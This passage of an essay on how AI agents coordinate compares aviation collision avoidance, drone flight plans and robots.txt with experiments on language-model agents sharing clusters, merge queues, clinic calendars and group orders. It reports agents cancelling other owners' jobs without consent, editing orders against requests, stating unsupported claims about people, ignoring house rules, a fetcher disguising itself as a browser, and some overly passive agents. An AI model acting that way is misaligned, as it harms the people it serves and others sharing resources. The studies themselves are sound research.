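Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of a likely collision and tells them how to avoid it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, sets the international standards for it. The equipment on each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and works out their distance, height and closing speed. Dividing distance by closing speed gives the time left, so two aircraft 14 kilometres apart and closing at 400 metres per second have 35 seconds.

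At cruising height, the collision-avoidance system TCAS warns the crew of nearby traffic about 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. At about 35 seconds, it tells them to climb or descend. The two aircraft exchange their choices by radio so that if one climbs, the other descends. If both choose the same direction at the same instant, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice. This tie-break is arbitrary, but it works because every aircraft follows it, just as drivers all keep to the same side of the road.

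Several competing manufacturers sell TCAS. Their products cooperate because they all implement the same published decision logic, and regulators approve the equipment before an airline can use it. The products therefore agree much more closely than they would if each maker interpreted a rulebook for itself. Flight recorders also show afterwards whether the crew followed the system's instructions.

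The worst failure had a cause outside the TCAS logic. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying mostly Russian schoolchildren and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One Swiss air traffic controller was covering two workstations while some of the usual equipment was down for maintenance, and he noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

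The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and they continued when the controller repeated his instruction. TCAS did not transmit its instructions to the ground, so the controller did not know he was contradicting them. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions, killing all 71 people on both planes.

Each crew obeyed a legitimate authority, and the planes would have missed each other if both crews had obeyed the same one. German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual also gave great weight to instructions from air traffic control. The same problem had already occurred in January 2001, when two Japanese airliners narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

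ICAO made the rule clear in 2003 by stating that a pilot must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. Engineers made the rule more resilient by changing the software so that it would reverse its instructions more reliably if one crew disobeyed, and European law required airliners to have the new version by December 2015. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air traffic control company of negligent homicide, so liability extended beyond the two crews to the organisation that had left one man in charge.

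### Drones that file their plans

Delivery drones have no pilot on board to watch for other aircraft, and a controller could not talk to thousands of them. Their operators therefore try to settle conflicts before take-off. Under a 2021 standard from ASTM International, an operator's software declares which blocks of airspace a flight will occupy and when. A shared lookup service shows it which other operators have plans nearby. If the new flight would overlap an existing one of equal priority, its operator normally has to choose another time or route. Higher-priority flights, such as those for emergency work, can displace others. The scheme resembles the reservation system for road junctions, except that no single manager assigns the slots.

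In July 2024, American regulators allowed the delivery companies Wing and Zipline to fly drones in the same airspace in the Dallas area without human observers on the ground. The regulator decides who may fly, and the companies keep their drones apart. Traffic is still light compared with what the companies hope for, so the Dallas flights are weak evidence of how well this arrangement would work in a crowded sky.

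Shared flight plans also protect a drone only from things that appear in them. In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones, flying one behind the other, hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane was not in the shared plans, and the second drone apparently received no warning from the first.

### Crawlers and a file that nobody has to read

Robots.txt, a text file that a website publishes, is the web's oldest rule of conduct for machines. It lists the pages that particular crawlers, or all crawlers, should stay out of. According to the newsletter of TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, Martijn Koster devised the file in 1994 because a crawler run by the science fiction novelist Charles Stross kept sending too many requests to Koster's server. The format became a published internet standard in 2022, but *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a successor, emphasises that servers do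 not enforce it.

For years the main crawlers belonged to search engines, and TinyFish argues that they complied because both sides gained: search engines got access to sites and sent visitors in return. The newsletter quotes figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, on how many pages were crawled for each visitor sent back in June 2025. Traditional search crawled about 14, OpenAI 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it benefits if the contrast looks large. If the figures are even roughly right, though, the incentives have changed. Search engines have a reason to obey if they want to remain welcome, but a crawler operator that only wants the text may gain by taking what more obedient crawlers leave alone.

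Websites responded with more prohibitions. *terms.txt* reports that in April 2023 almost none of the text in some large web collections came from sites that restricted AI crawlers in robots.txt. A year later the share was over 5%, and over a quarter for the most actively maintained sites. Site owners did not choose all of these rules. According to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a hosting company or publishing platform generates or modifies the file for most websites. Squarespace's AI opt-out is off by default, while merchants on the Polish shopping platform IdoSell have to turn on a setting to let AI crawlers in. An AI company could fairly ask whose wishes the file expresses, although that would hardly justify ignoring it.

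Over 40 days, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) recorded crawler visits to 36 websites they controlled, changing the sites' robots.txt files along the way. The crawlers complied less as the instructions became stricter. One would expect this from a norm without sanctions, since a crawler gives up far more by obeying a complete ban than by obeying a mild request. AI search crawlers were among those that rarely checked the file at all.

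The most recent measurements concern AI agents that fetch a page to answer a user's question. Between September and November 2026, Chen, Canini and colleagues ran test pages on their own servers, asked several AI companies' search services about them, and recorded every request the servers received (*Fetch, Read, Reuse*, 2026). Each page address contained a tag that identified the service.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
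|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its own name when it fetches a page | Yes | Yes | No, it presents itself as an ordinary browser |
| Observed reading robots.txt | No | Yes | No, but its requests for the file would be hard to identify |
| Typical page requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Waits and retries as told when a server is overloaded | No | No, it does not retry | No |

Anthropic's fetcher had read robots.txt within the previous hour for 99.9% of its page requests. Among ten consumer chat apps, only one clearly read the file before fetching a page. Because the test sites allowed every crawler, the study shows which services read the rules but not which would have broken a ban. It also does not cover the separate crawlers that gather training data.

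It is unclear whether the OpenAI fetcher was breaking a rule. The 2022 standard covers crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. OpenAI says robots.txt may not apply to these fetches, while Anthropic makes no such exception for its own. Either reading is defensible, since the agent acts for one person, as a browser does, but software reads the page. People wrote the rule for the crawlers they knew in 1994, and each company now decides for itself whether its new agent counts as one.

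Breaches can also be very hard to detect. Chen and colleagues counted 8,286 requests from xAI's fetcher, which came from 7,774 addresses on about 1,260 networks. Without the tags, a site owner could hardly have distinguished them from visits by people using web browsers. A crawler that gives a name may also be lying, because nothing in the request proves its identity. Site owners can use blocking services that turn away suspected crawlers at the network's edge. This form of regimentation protects better than a file that crawlers can ignore, but it works only if the service recognises the crawler.

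American courts have given site owners limited help. According to TinyFish, a federal judge compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign in December 2025. Reddit is instead suing Anthropic for breach of Reddit's terms of service.

Companies can still change their behaviour without a court order. Websites can mark a page "no-store" to request that others not keep a copy. In early October 2026 Anthropic's service was ignoring this mark on the test pages, but from 17 October it fetched those pages afresh every time. Chen and colleagues do not know why this changed. The service still reused an old copy of at least one public page with the same mark.

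### Which cases AI agents resemble

| | Do both sides lose from a clash? | Approval before entry | Can others see a breach? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Yes in a crash, less so over who goes first | A permit in California | Usually, since streets are full of cameras | The company, increasingly |
| Ships | Yes | Certificates for ships and officers | Mostly after an accident | Owners, in proportion to fault |
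| Airliners | Yes, almost totally | Approved equipment and licensed crews | Yes, from recorders and radar | Airlines and air traffic control |
| Delivery drones | Yes | The regulator approves each operator | Yes, against the filed plan | The operator |
| Web crawlers | No, the site bears most of the cost | None | Only if the crawler is identifiable | Largely unsettled |

General-purpose AI agents on the open internet are most like the crawlers, and some of the fetchers that Chen and colleagues tested are such agents. Anyone can release one without a licence. An agent that floods a booking system or misleads a seller harms other people but seldom itself, and its victims may not be able to tell whose agent it was. The most relevant of the five records is therefore that of robots.txt, which is discouraging for any rulebook that depends on goodwill.

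Agents that work inside a shared codebase or computing cluster are in a better position. The operator can refuse them entry, require them to identify themselves and log each action, much as regulators and filed flight plans provide control over drones. The comparison is imperfect because two drones share the goal of avoiding each other, while two agents may compete for the last of the computing budget.

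TCAS is the least like a general-purpose agent. It only chooses between up and down, both aircraft use the same logic, and nobody disputes the goal. Rules for agents with open-ended tasks will also need general standards, and "good seamanship" shows how much argument those can cause. Self-driving cars show another risk, because thousands of copies of one model can misread a rule in the same way at the same time.

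A conflict much like the one at Überlingen could still occur among agents. Two agents on the cluster might each be told by its owner to finish tonight and by the rulebook to let the other go first in some circumstances. One developer might have built its agent to put the owner first, and the other to put the rulebook first. Each agent would have good reason to obey the authority it follows. Unless the rulebook also states which authority takes priority, and both developers have built in that ranking, neither agent can predict what the other will do.

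## Can agents learn shared norms without a written code?

Agents can learn shared norms without a written code if they train together, or if they meet often and remember what happened each time. Agents that trained apart and meet for the first time do worse, because each may have learned a different way of doing the same thing. The most capable models of late 2026 have narrowed this gap but not closed it.

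The case for learning is that agents can pick up a custom from experience for any situation that keeps recurring, while drafters can only write rules for situations they have thought of. Customs can also change as conditions change, without a committee having to revise them, and no company can draft them in its own favour.

### Road rules that nobody programmed

*Emergent Road Rules In Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simulated cars would develop traffic rules by themselves. A car gained a point for reaching its destination and lost one for hitting something or leaving the road, with small penalties for slow progress and jerky driving. It sensed its surroundings by measuring distances of up to 50 metres along a fan of rays. The cars learned by trial and error at a four-way junction, on a highway and on maps of real streets.

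Seven familiar habits appeared. The cars stopped at traffic signals, kept to lanes and slowed for pedestrians. At junctions, the first car to arrive left first about 85% of the time. Cars also signalled their direction to the car behind, kept their distance from the car in front, and sorted themselves into fast and slow lanes on the highway.

These habits depended on poor visibility and heavy traffic. A car that could see everything could often cross safely on red, so it had little use for the signal. When the researchers blanked out some of the rays at random, the cars obeyed the signal more. They kept to lanes most consistently with a quarter or half of the rays missing, but learned poorly with three quarters missing. A car alone at the junction ignored the signal, a few cars circled as if on a roundabout, and eight cars formed two lanes on the right-hand side of the road.

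The result for following distance is weaker than it looks. About 98% of the cars kept a safe gap, but the definition of "safe" assumed that the car in front would hold its speed. By this measure, two cars each travelling at 20 metres per second would need no gap, whereas the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula required 29 metres in the earlier example.

A larger limitation is that every car ran the same neural network, so each was in effect interacting with copies of itself. The signal showed the cars one of three numbers, and the researchers had to watch each trained network to find out which number it treated as red. A network from a separate training run might treat the same number as green. Cars from the two runs could then collide even though both had learned to obey the signal.

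### Inferring a rule from what others do

A newcomer can learn faster by watching an established group than by trial and error. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built agents that assume everyone around them follows some shared set of norms and try to work out which. The agents live in a simulated orchard beside a river. Apples earn them reward but grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier, so somebody has to clean it. A learner considers 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory, and others are obligations, such as requiring a cleaner to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty.

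Suppose a learner thinks there is a 5% chance that the territory rule is in force, and then sees an agent walk past an easy apple on a neighbour's land. An agent might do this 90% of the time if the rule exists, but only 20% of the time if it doesn't. The learner uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, to multiply the odds in favour of the territory rule by 90/20, or 4.5. If the agent takes the apple instead, the learner multiplies the odds by 10/80, or one eighth.

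| What the learner has seen | Odds for the rule | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.05 | 5% |
| One agent passes up an apple | 0.24 | 19% |
| A second does | 1.07 | 52% |
| A third does | 4.8 | 83% |
| A fourth does | 21.6 | 96% |
| A fifth agent takes the apple | 2.7 | 73% |

These figures are illustrative. The real agents calculate theirs by planning what a reward-seeking agent would do with and without each rule. Passing up an apple is good evidence of a rule because the agent gives up a reward.

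A learner that joined three experienced agents picked up most of their five norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. Groups that followed the norms gathered more apples, and far fewer of their fields died.

The learner also came to believe in rules that nobody was following. By the end of a run it had found 83% of the real norms, but these made up only 32% of the rules it was confident about. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones. Another banned moving when the river was more than 55% dirty, which the learner inferred because the cleaners never let the river get that bad. The learner also doubted a real rule, that farmers must pay cleaners. It gave this rule only a 40% chance of existing because farmers had to chase cleaners around the orchard to pay them and often failed.

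Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also gave agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. The ban on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because a novice had only one or two agents in the same role to watch. Three agents that started with no norms still converged on some, many of which served no purpose. They did this by trying out rules they thought possible and treating each other's compliance as evidence that those rules existed.

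The designers gave each agent in the orchard a built-in penalty for breaking any rule it believed in, and no agent punished another. They argue that designers can often give machines a motive to comply. One designer can do that for all its agents, but an owner whose agent would gain by taking the neighbour's apples has a reason to leave the penalty out. The method therefore shows how agents can learn what a norm is but doesn't explain why a rival's agent would follow it.

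### Names that populations agree on

The language models mentioned earlier, which settled on shared names, had no special mechanism for learning norms. In the main experiment of *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each agent chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points if its partner chose the same letter and losing 50 if not. It could see only its last five meetings, and its instructions described a two-player game without mentioning a wider population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using one letter by round 15. Populations of 200 converged about as quickly.

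When the options were Q and M, all 40 populations of agents running Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, settled on M, even though agents with no history picked each letter about half the time. The bias came from how agents reacted to a mixed history. An agent that had played Q against M, then M against Q, chose M next 55% of the time. With the letters swapped, that history would have led to M 45% of the time if agents treated the letters alike, but it led to M 85% of the time. Each extra M then became part of another agent's history.

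Flint Ashery and colleagues next added "committed" agents that always used the rival letter, and measured how many it took to overturn an established convention.

| Model | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 | None, it changed by itself |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) could estimate a tipping threshold for seven of twelve language models. Two tipped at 20%, and five needed 30% or more. In two others, no minority tested overturned the convention. In Young's models, described earlier, the threshold depends on the payoffs, but here both letters had the same payoff, so the differences came from the language models. People in a similar experiment tipped at about 25%. A designer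 therefore cannot assume that a custom among agents will be as robust as the same custom among people.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg object that the models may have recognised a textbook game and repeated its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that when asked, the models described a game with a single partner. The best strategy with one partner is to keep using the first letter that works, which would have left different pairs using different letters. The reply is convincing about how the populations converged, but for a rulebook, the source of the agreement matters less than whether agents with different training would share it.

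Those populations each contained copies of a single model. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed large, medium and small models from the same family and filled each one's memory with its own meaningless label. In all seven families, the population most often adopted the strongest model's label. When three models of similar size came from different families, the population adopted their labels 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is close to chance. Mixed groups can reach a shared norm if they interact for long enough, but the owner of the strongest model may have the most influence over that norm without writing any rules.

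### Norms taken from people and put into words

Designers can also study behaviour, extract the norms behind it and give them to agents as text. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, recorded 3,456 encounters between 96 people, one playing a pedestrian and the other a driver at a crossing. Players lost points for changing speed, gained 50 for crossing first, and paid heavily for a collision. By comparing good encounters with bad ones, the researchers identified three principles:

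- It should become clear early who will go first.
- One party should claim priority while the other yields, so that they neither race nor both hang back.
- The party with the better position or speed should usually be the one to go.

They added these principles to the instructions of five language models. The models were too slow to play in real time, so the researchers trained small, fast programs to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One program copied decisions the model made when given the principles, and another copied decisions it made when given a plain description of the task. When the programs played with people, the first program's teams scored nearly four times as high as the second's. They also scored 43% higher than teams of two people.

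The fourfold gain is large in part because the baseline was poor. A program based on a simple instruction to put safety first came within about 12% of the same score. Matches between programs give stronger evidence for spelling out the norms, since no program trained to imitate human recordings did as well in them. The third principle mattered most when a program met an exact copy of itself, because without it neither copy had a reason to be the one that yielded.

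### Strangers at the card table

All these methods give agents some shared experience or instructions. In the harder case, which researchers call zero-shot coordination, independently developed agents must cooperate the first time they meet.

The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. Together they must play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They may give only a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in another player's hand. Good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. "This card is red" might mean "play it now" to one pair and "do not throw it away" to another, and either reading works if both partners share it.

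Agents that practise only with copies of themselves develop such codes and score almost perfectly, but a separate training run may produce a different code. One remedy, off-belief learning, trains agents at first to read a hint only for its literal content. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared these older methods with current language models, which wrote programs to play the game and improved them by testing each one with copies of itself. One test partner was the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players have published.

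| Player | With itself | With another run of the same method | With the Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-practice | 24.5 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with the written conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 20.3 |

Off-belief learning made separately trained agents compatible with each other, but hardly helped them play with a bot that used human conventions. Claude did far better with that bot, even without instructions. When given the conventions as text, Claude scored nearly as well with the bot as the bot does with itself (21.1). The text made no consistent difference with other bots that had learned from records of human games, so its benefit seems to depend on the partner following the same conventions.

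*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller game in which players score lower without a shared convention. Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. They earn 10 points if both know that "on" means cat, but average 0 if Bob has to guess what the light means. Removing the wall guarantees 5 points, so it is the best choice when they share no convention.

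Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that "on" usually means cat, although it had noted that neither meaning was inherently better. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. Other agents relied on alphabetical order, which puts cat before dog in English but reverses them in German (*Hund*, *Katze*). The models consistently removed the wall when the researchers gave them a short shared text telling them not to rely on arbitrary conventions. But the same text made them too cautious in games where they could have built a convention as they played.

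The problem may be shrinking as models become more capable. Chirra and colleagues also tested agents in Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen where some layouts require partners to establish a convention during the game. In one of these layouts, agents trained by ordinary self-practice averaged 145 points with their training partner and −81 with an agent from a separate training run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 174 and 172 in the equivalent pairings. Programs written by models from different developers also worked well together, and the best pairing combined programs by the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

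This is the best current evidence that strangers could coordinate without a written code, but it comes from games in which both players receive the same score, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The weaker models that many owners will use did worse. The trend is not uniform either. Hayler and colleagues found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe option in the cat-and-dog game far less often than GPT-5.2.

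### When experience is enough

Learned norms are likely to be enough where the same agents meet often, can see what the others do, and lose little from early mistakes. Agents that share a codebase for months could settle on names for their branches, or learn that one of them usually handles the tests, and a mismatch only wastes a little time. Cars that learned who goes first by trial and error would sometimes crash while learning.

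Strangers need a written rule when a mismatch has serious consequences and several answers seem equally natural. In the cat-and-dog game, a sentence fixing the meaning of the light would raise the score by 5 points a round over the safest play without one. Writing also helps preserve duties that rarely arise, such as making way for an ambulance, because newcomers may never see anyone perform them.

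A written code can also state what is allowed. If an agent on the computing cluster has never seen another agent cancel a job, it cannot tell from that alone whether cancelling is forbidden or has never been necessary. It can find out by reading one line of the cluster's written policy.

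## Do language-model agents coordinate better when the rules are written down?

Language-model agents usually coordinate better when somebody writes down the rule they lack. In some experiments, adding a paragraph of instructions made a group of separate agents outperform a single agent that served everybody. In others, agents broke a rule they had been given, or acted before an important message reached them.

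### One agent each, or one for everybody

In four settings, including the computing cluster, Paliskara and colleagues compared a single coordinator that received every owner's request with separate agents that could message one another. In all 77 scenarios, the owners wanted more than the shared resource could supply. The researchers tested up to five models in each setting: Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI, and Qwen3.8 Max from Alibaba.

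The table gives the results for Opus 5, then Sonnet 5. The first two rows show what share of the best possible plan's value the agents delivered. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who lost the slot got another. The last row shows how often a group order or booking met one owner's explicit request.

| Setting | What the agents share | Separate agents | One coordinator |
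|---|---|---|---|
| Computing cluster | A night's token budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Merge queue | Test machines before a software release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% |
| Personal assistants | A food order or a trip | 44%, 37% | 88%, 75% |

Dividing the work may by itself cause some of the gap. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that even teams with a shared goal did not reliably beat a single agent.

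On the cluster, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. The GPT and Qwen agents instead killed or shrank other owners' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually delivered more value. These agents broke no written rule, because the cluster's policy let any agent cancel any job.

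Paliskara and colleagues suspected that no agent was taking responsibility for deciding what to cut, so they added a lead agent to the Claude teams. They gave it no jobs of its own and told it to spend the budget where it would do the most good instead of dividing it equally. Teams with a lead scored higher at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, even when the lead could only advise and every agent kept the power to cancel jobs. With a further instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight overtook the coordinator. Additional rules, such as not rearguing the lead's decisions, changed the average score by less than a point.

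### A stated order of priority

The merge queue belongs to a software project that is about to publish a release. Four agents must each repair one change to the program, get it through automated tests and merge it before a deadline. In the hardest scenario, the four changes need 130 minutes on the only test machine, but only 105 minutes remain. The best plan is to drop the change that adds a formatting option and merge the other three, one of which closes a security hole.

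The agents' notes already told them to merge the most valuable set and let the least critical change slip. The coordinator had the same instruction and put the more valuable of two changes first at least 97% of the time. Separate agents did so 19–49% of the time, no better than chance. An agent that starts with only its own owner's reasons cannot use such a principle to tell where its change ranks.

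Paliskara and colleagues tried several more specific texts. The table shows the value each team merged, averaged over three scenarios.

| Added instructions | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 78% |
| A charter: agree early on an order, by value per minute of testing | 84% | 80% |
| The charter, with "value" defined as the harm the owner described if the change misses the release | 96% | 85% |
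| The release manager's own order for the four changes | 96% | 83% |
| The same order, and the last change in it withdraws at once | 81% | 98% |
| The same order, and a lead agent that announces which change is out | 97% | 97% |
| *One coordinator, with none of these* | 92% | 93% |

The release manager's order worked well for Opus 5, but it nearly gave the agents the answer because it listed that night's four changes by name, which a published rulebook cannot do. The charter is closer to what a rulebook could contain, but it had little effect until it defined "value". The definition also ruled out judging a change by its size or by how finished it looked.

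The instruction to withdraw raised Sonnet 5 from 83% to 98% but lowered Opus 5 from 96% to 81%. It also required the next agent in line to withdraw if the remaining changes would not fit, so Opus 5 agents may have given up too readily. Chance may also have affected these results, since most of these versions had only four or five runs per scenario. More organisation did not always help. In the hardest scenario, Opus 5 agents that knew the order merged 97% of the possible value, but only 45% when they also had a lead that did not have to announce a cut.

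### A required procedure

In the clinic, patients phone during one morning and each caller has a separate agent, so a team has between 17 and 52 agents. The calendar is full, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent must move someone's routine appointment, then rebook that person and tell them.

One patient, Dennis Ashfold, is 77 and takes warfarin, which thins the blood. A dentist has just given him an antibiotic that can make warfarin dangerously strong, so he needs a blood test today. In one version he explains all this himself. In the other, he rings only to move next week's test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic to a different agent more than an hour later, while asking about her inhaler.

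Splitting the facts this way badly hurt some teams. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents succeeded with 93% of urgent patients when each patient gave all the facts, close to the coordinator's 97%. When the facts were scattered, the agents succeeded with 57%, compared with 93% for the coordinator. Being able to send messages did not solve the problem and may have distracted some agents. Opus 5 teams did better without a messaging tool (81%) than with one (70%), although the teams without it could still read each other's notes on patients' records.

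Missing facts were only part of the problem. The clinic's policy already said that agents could move a routine booking to make room for a sicker patient, but Opus 5 agents often offered urgent patients a later day instead, and Sonnet 5 agents often suggested the waiting list or self-care. Paliskara and colleagues therefore turned the permission into a procedure. Before ending a call without a booking, an agent had to reread the patient's chart and check the appointments already booked for that day. It then had to book a slot or record which clinician had said the patient could wait. The researchers also instructed agents to act on news about a patient who was not on the line, and to finish the booking before doing anything else.

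With these instructions, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams did better than their coordinators, which reached 84.3% and 74.2%. A written procedure can therefore fix much of what goes wrong among separate agents. The coordinators never received the new instructions and might have improved as well, so the result does not show that separate agents are better than one.

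The instruction to act on second-hand news seems to have mattered more for Sonnet 5. Without it, the instructions raised Sonnet 5 to only 82.9%, but worked about as well as the full set for Opus 5. The records point to a possible reason. When Opus 5 teams failed a patient whose facts were scattered, one agent had gathered every relevant fact by the end of the morning in 80% of cases, compared with 47% for Sonnet 5 teams. A written rule can therefore help agents spread information if it tells them what to do with what they hear.

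### House rules that agents broke

The personal assistants had to place a group order or book a trip. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner budget of $92. Darius, who has coeliac disease, left a note asking the group not to spend its budget on certified gluten-free dishes for him, because two side dishes will do. An order that follows his note comes to $91.90 and gives everyone else a proper meal.

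In most runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request, for example by removing an item the owner wanted or adding one the owner had declined. In 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs, an agent also stated something about a person that none of its information supported. A Claude model made these judgements, and nobody compared them with human ones. The agents had not been told to deceive, so this is a different problem from deliberate false reporting.

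Paliskara and colleagues then added a page of house rules to every agent's instructions. The rules for food orders included not checking out until everyone had something in the cart, and not changing another person's items until that person's agent had agreed. The table shows the results across all orders and trips.

| | Opus 5, before and after | Sonnet 5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Request respected | 44% → 58% | 37% → 61% |
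| Orders and bookings that left somebody out | 13% → 7% | 28% → 17% |
| Runs with an edit against the request | 73% → 73% | 74% → 58% |
| Such edits to another person's items made before hearing from that person's agent | 97% → 93% | 97% → 91% |

The rules helped, but both teams still performed well below their coordinators. Agents more often obeyed the rule about checking out, perhaps because it requires only one check. They mostly ignored the rule about asking first, which would have meant stopping before each edit to wait for a reply when the deadline was 21 minutes away. Paliskara and colleagues conclude that agents failed partly because they did not follow rules they knew.

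Messages also often arrived too late, because an agent busy with one task sees a new message only after finishing that task. In 94–99% of completed orders and bookings without the house rules, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the request had arrived in time in only 47–67%. The group respected the request in 56–68% of cases when it arrived in time, compared with 19–36% when it did not.

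The researchers tried to fix this by changing the software so that an agent could not check out until it had read all its messages. They reran failed episodes, some with this change and some without, because a failed run may succeed the second time by luck. For Opus 5, 73.1% of reruns succeeded with the change, against 45.5% without it. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Letting only a designated lead check out made almost no difference, since the lead could also act before reading its messages.

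The check is a form of regimentation, because an agent cannot skip it. It also shows that the house rules could not supply missing facts. A rule helps most when the agents already have the relevant facts and lack only a shared priority or procedure, as they did at the merge queue. If the agent placing Darius's order has not received his request, it cannot take the request into account, however well the rules rank everyone's wishes.

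Anthropic found a similar weakness in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

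Calling a text a constitution does little by itself to make agents follow it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated town whose constitution nobody enforced at first, and where reporting a crime had no effect. A population running on xAI's Grok lost all ten of its agents within four days.

### Breaking a tie between identical agents

A simpler experiment, based on the dining philosophers problem, gives the clearest case of a short rule solving a coordination problem. In this classic computing puzzle, five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, no forks remain and everyone waits for a neighbour, which is called a deadlock.

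In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the problem to groups of five agents. The agents in each group ran the same model and had to move at the same time without communicating. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, with three other models in between. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs. Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one thing at a time for Gemini.

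| Change | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per time step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait sometimes before reaching | 0% | 0.28 |
| A rule on which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |

Under the last rule, philosophers in even-numbered seats take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats take the left fork first. This rule produced the most meals and needed no messages, whereas three rounds of discussion took four or five times as many calls to the model. A single round of discussion did not help, probably because agents that all change their plans at once can clash again.

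One agent could ignore the rule without causing a deadlock, although Hasan and BusiReddyGari say everybody must follow it for it to work. A deadlock of this type requires all five philosophers to hold the fork on the same side. That can't happen as long as at least one philosopher in an even seat and one in an odd seat take the correct fork first.

The test of the rule used only 20 runs, so the true rate of deadlock could be as high as 16%. It also used only one model, which is now well out of date. Some models had the opposite problem of waiting too much. Largely for this reason, Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60% of runs even when philosophers took turns, which should make the task easy.

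Copies of one model especially need rules that give them different things to do, because they tend to make the same choice. Anthropic found that when 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested service 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

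A naming rule would solve the first problem, since no agent gains from a duplicate name. A limit on requests is more like the fishing rule on the lake, because an agent that secretly exceeds the limit may get more jobs through. The sellers in Anthropic's simulated market would also have gained by breaking an agreement to compete on price.

Instructions also help little when agents lack something other than coordination. Anthropic told some of the game-building groups which teams to form, and told others to take assignments from one agent acting as chief executive. Neither instruction made much difference. The games were confusing and hard to learn in every version, which Anthropic attributes to the models' poor taste in games.

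### Goals that cannot both be met

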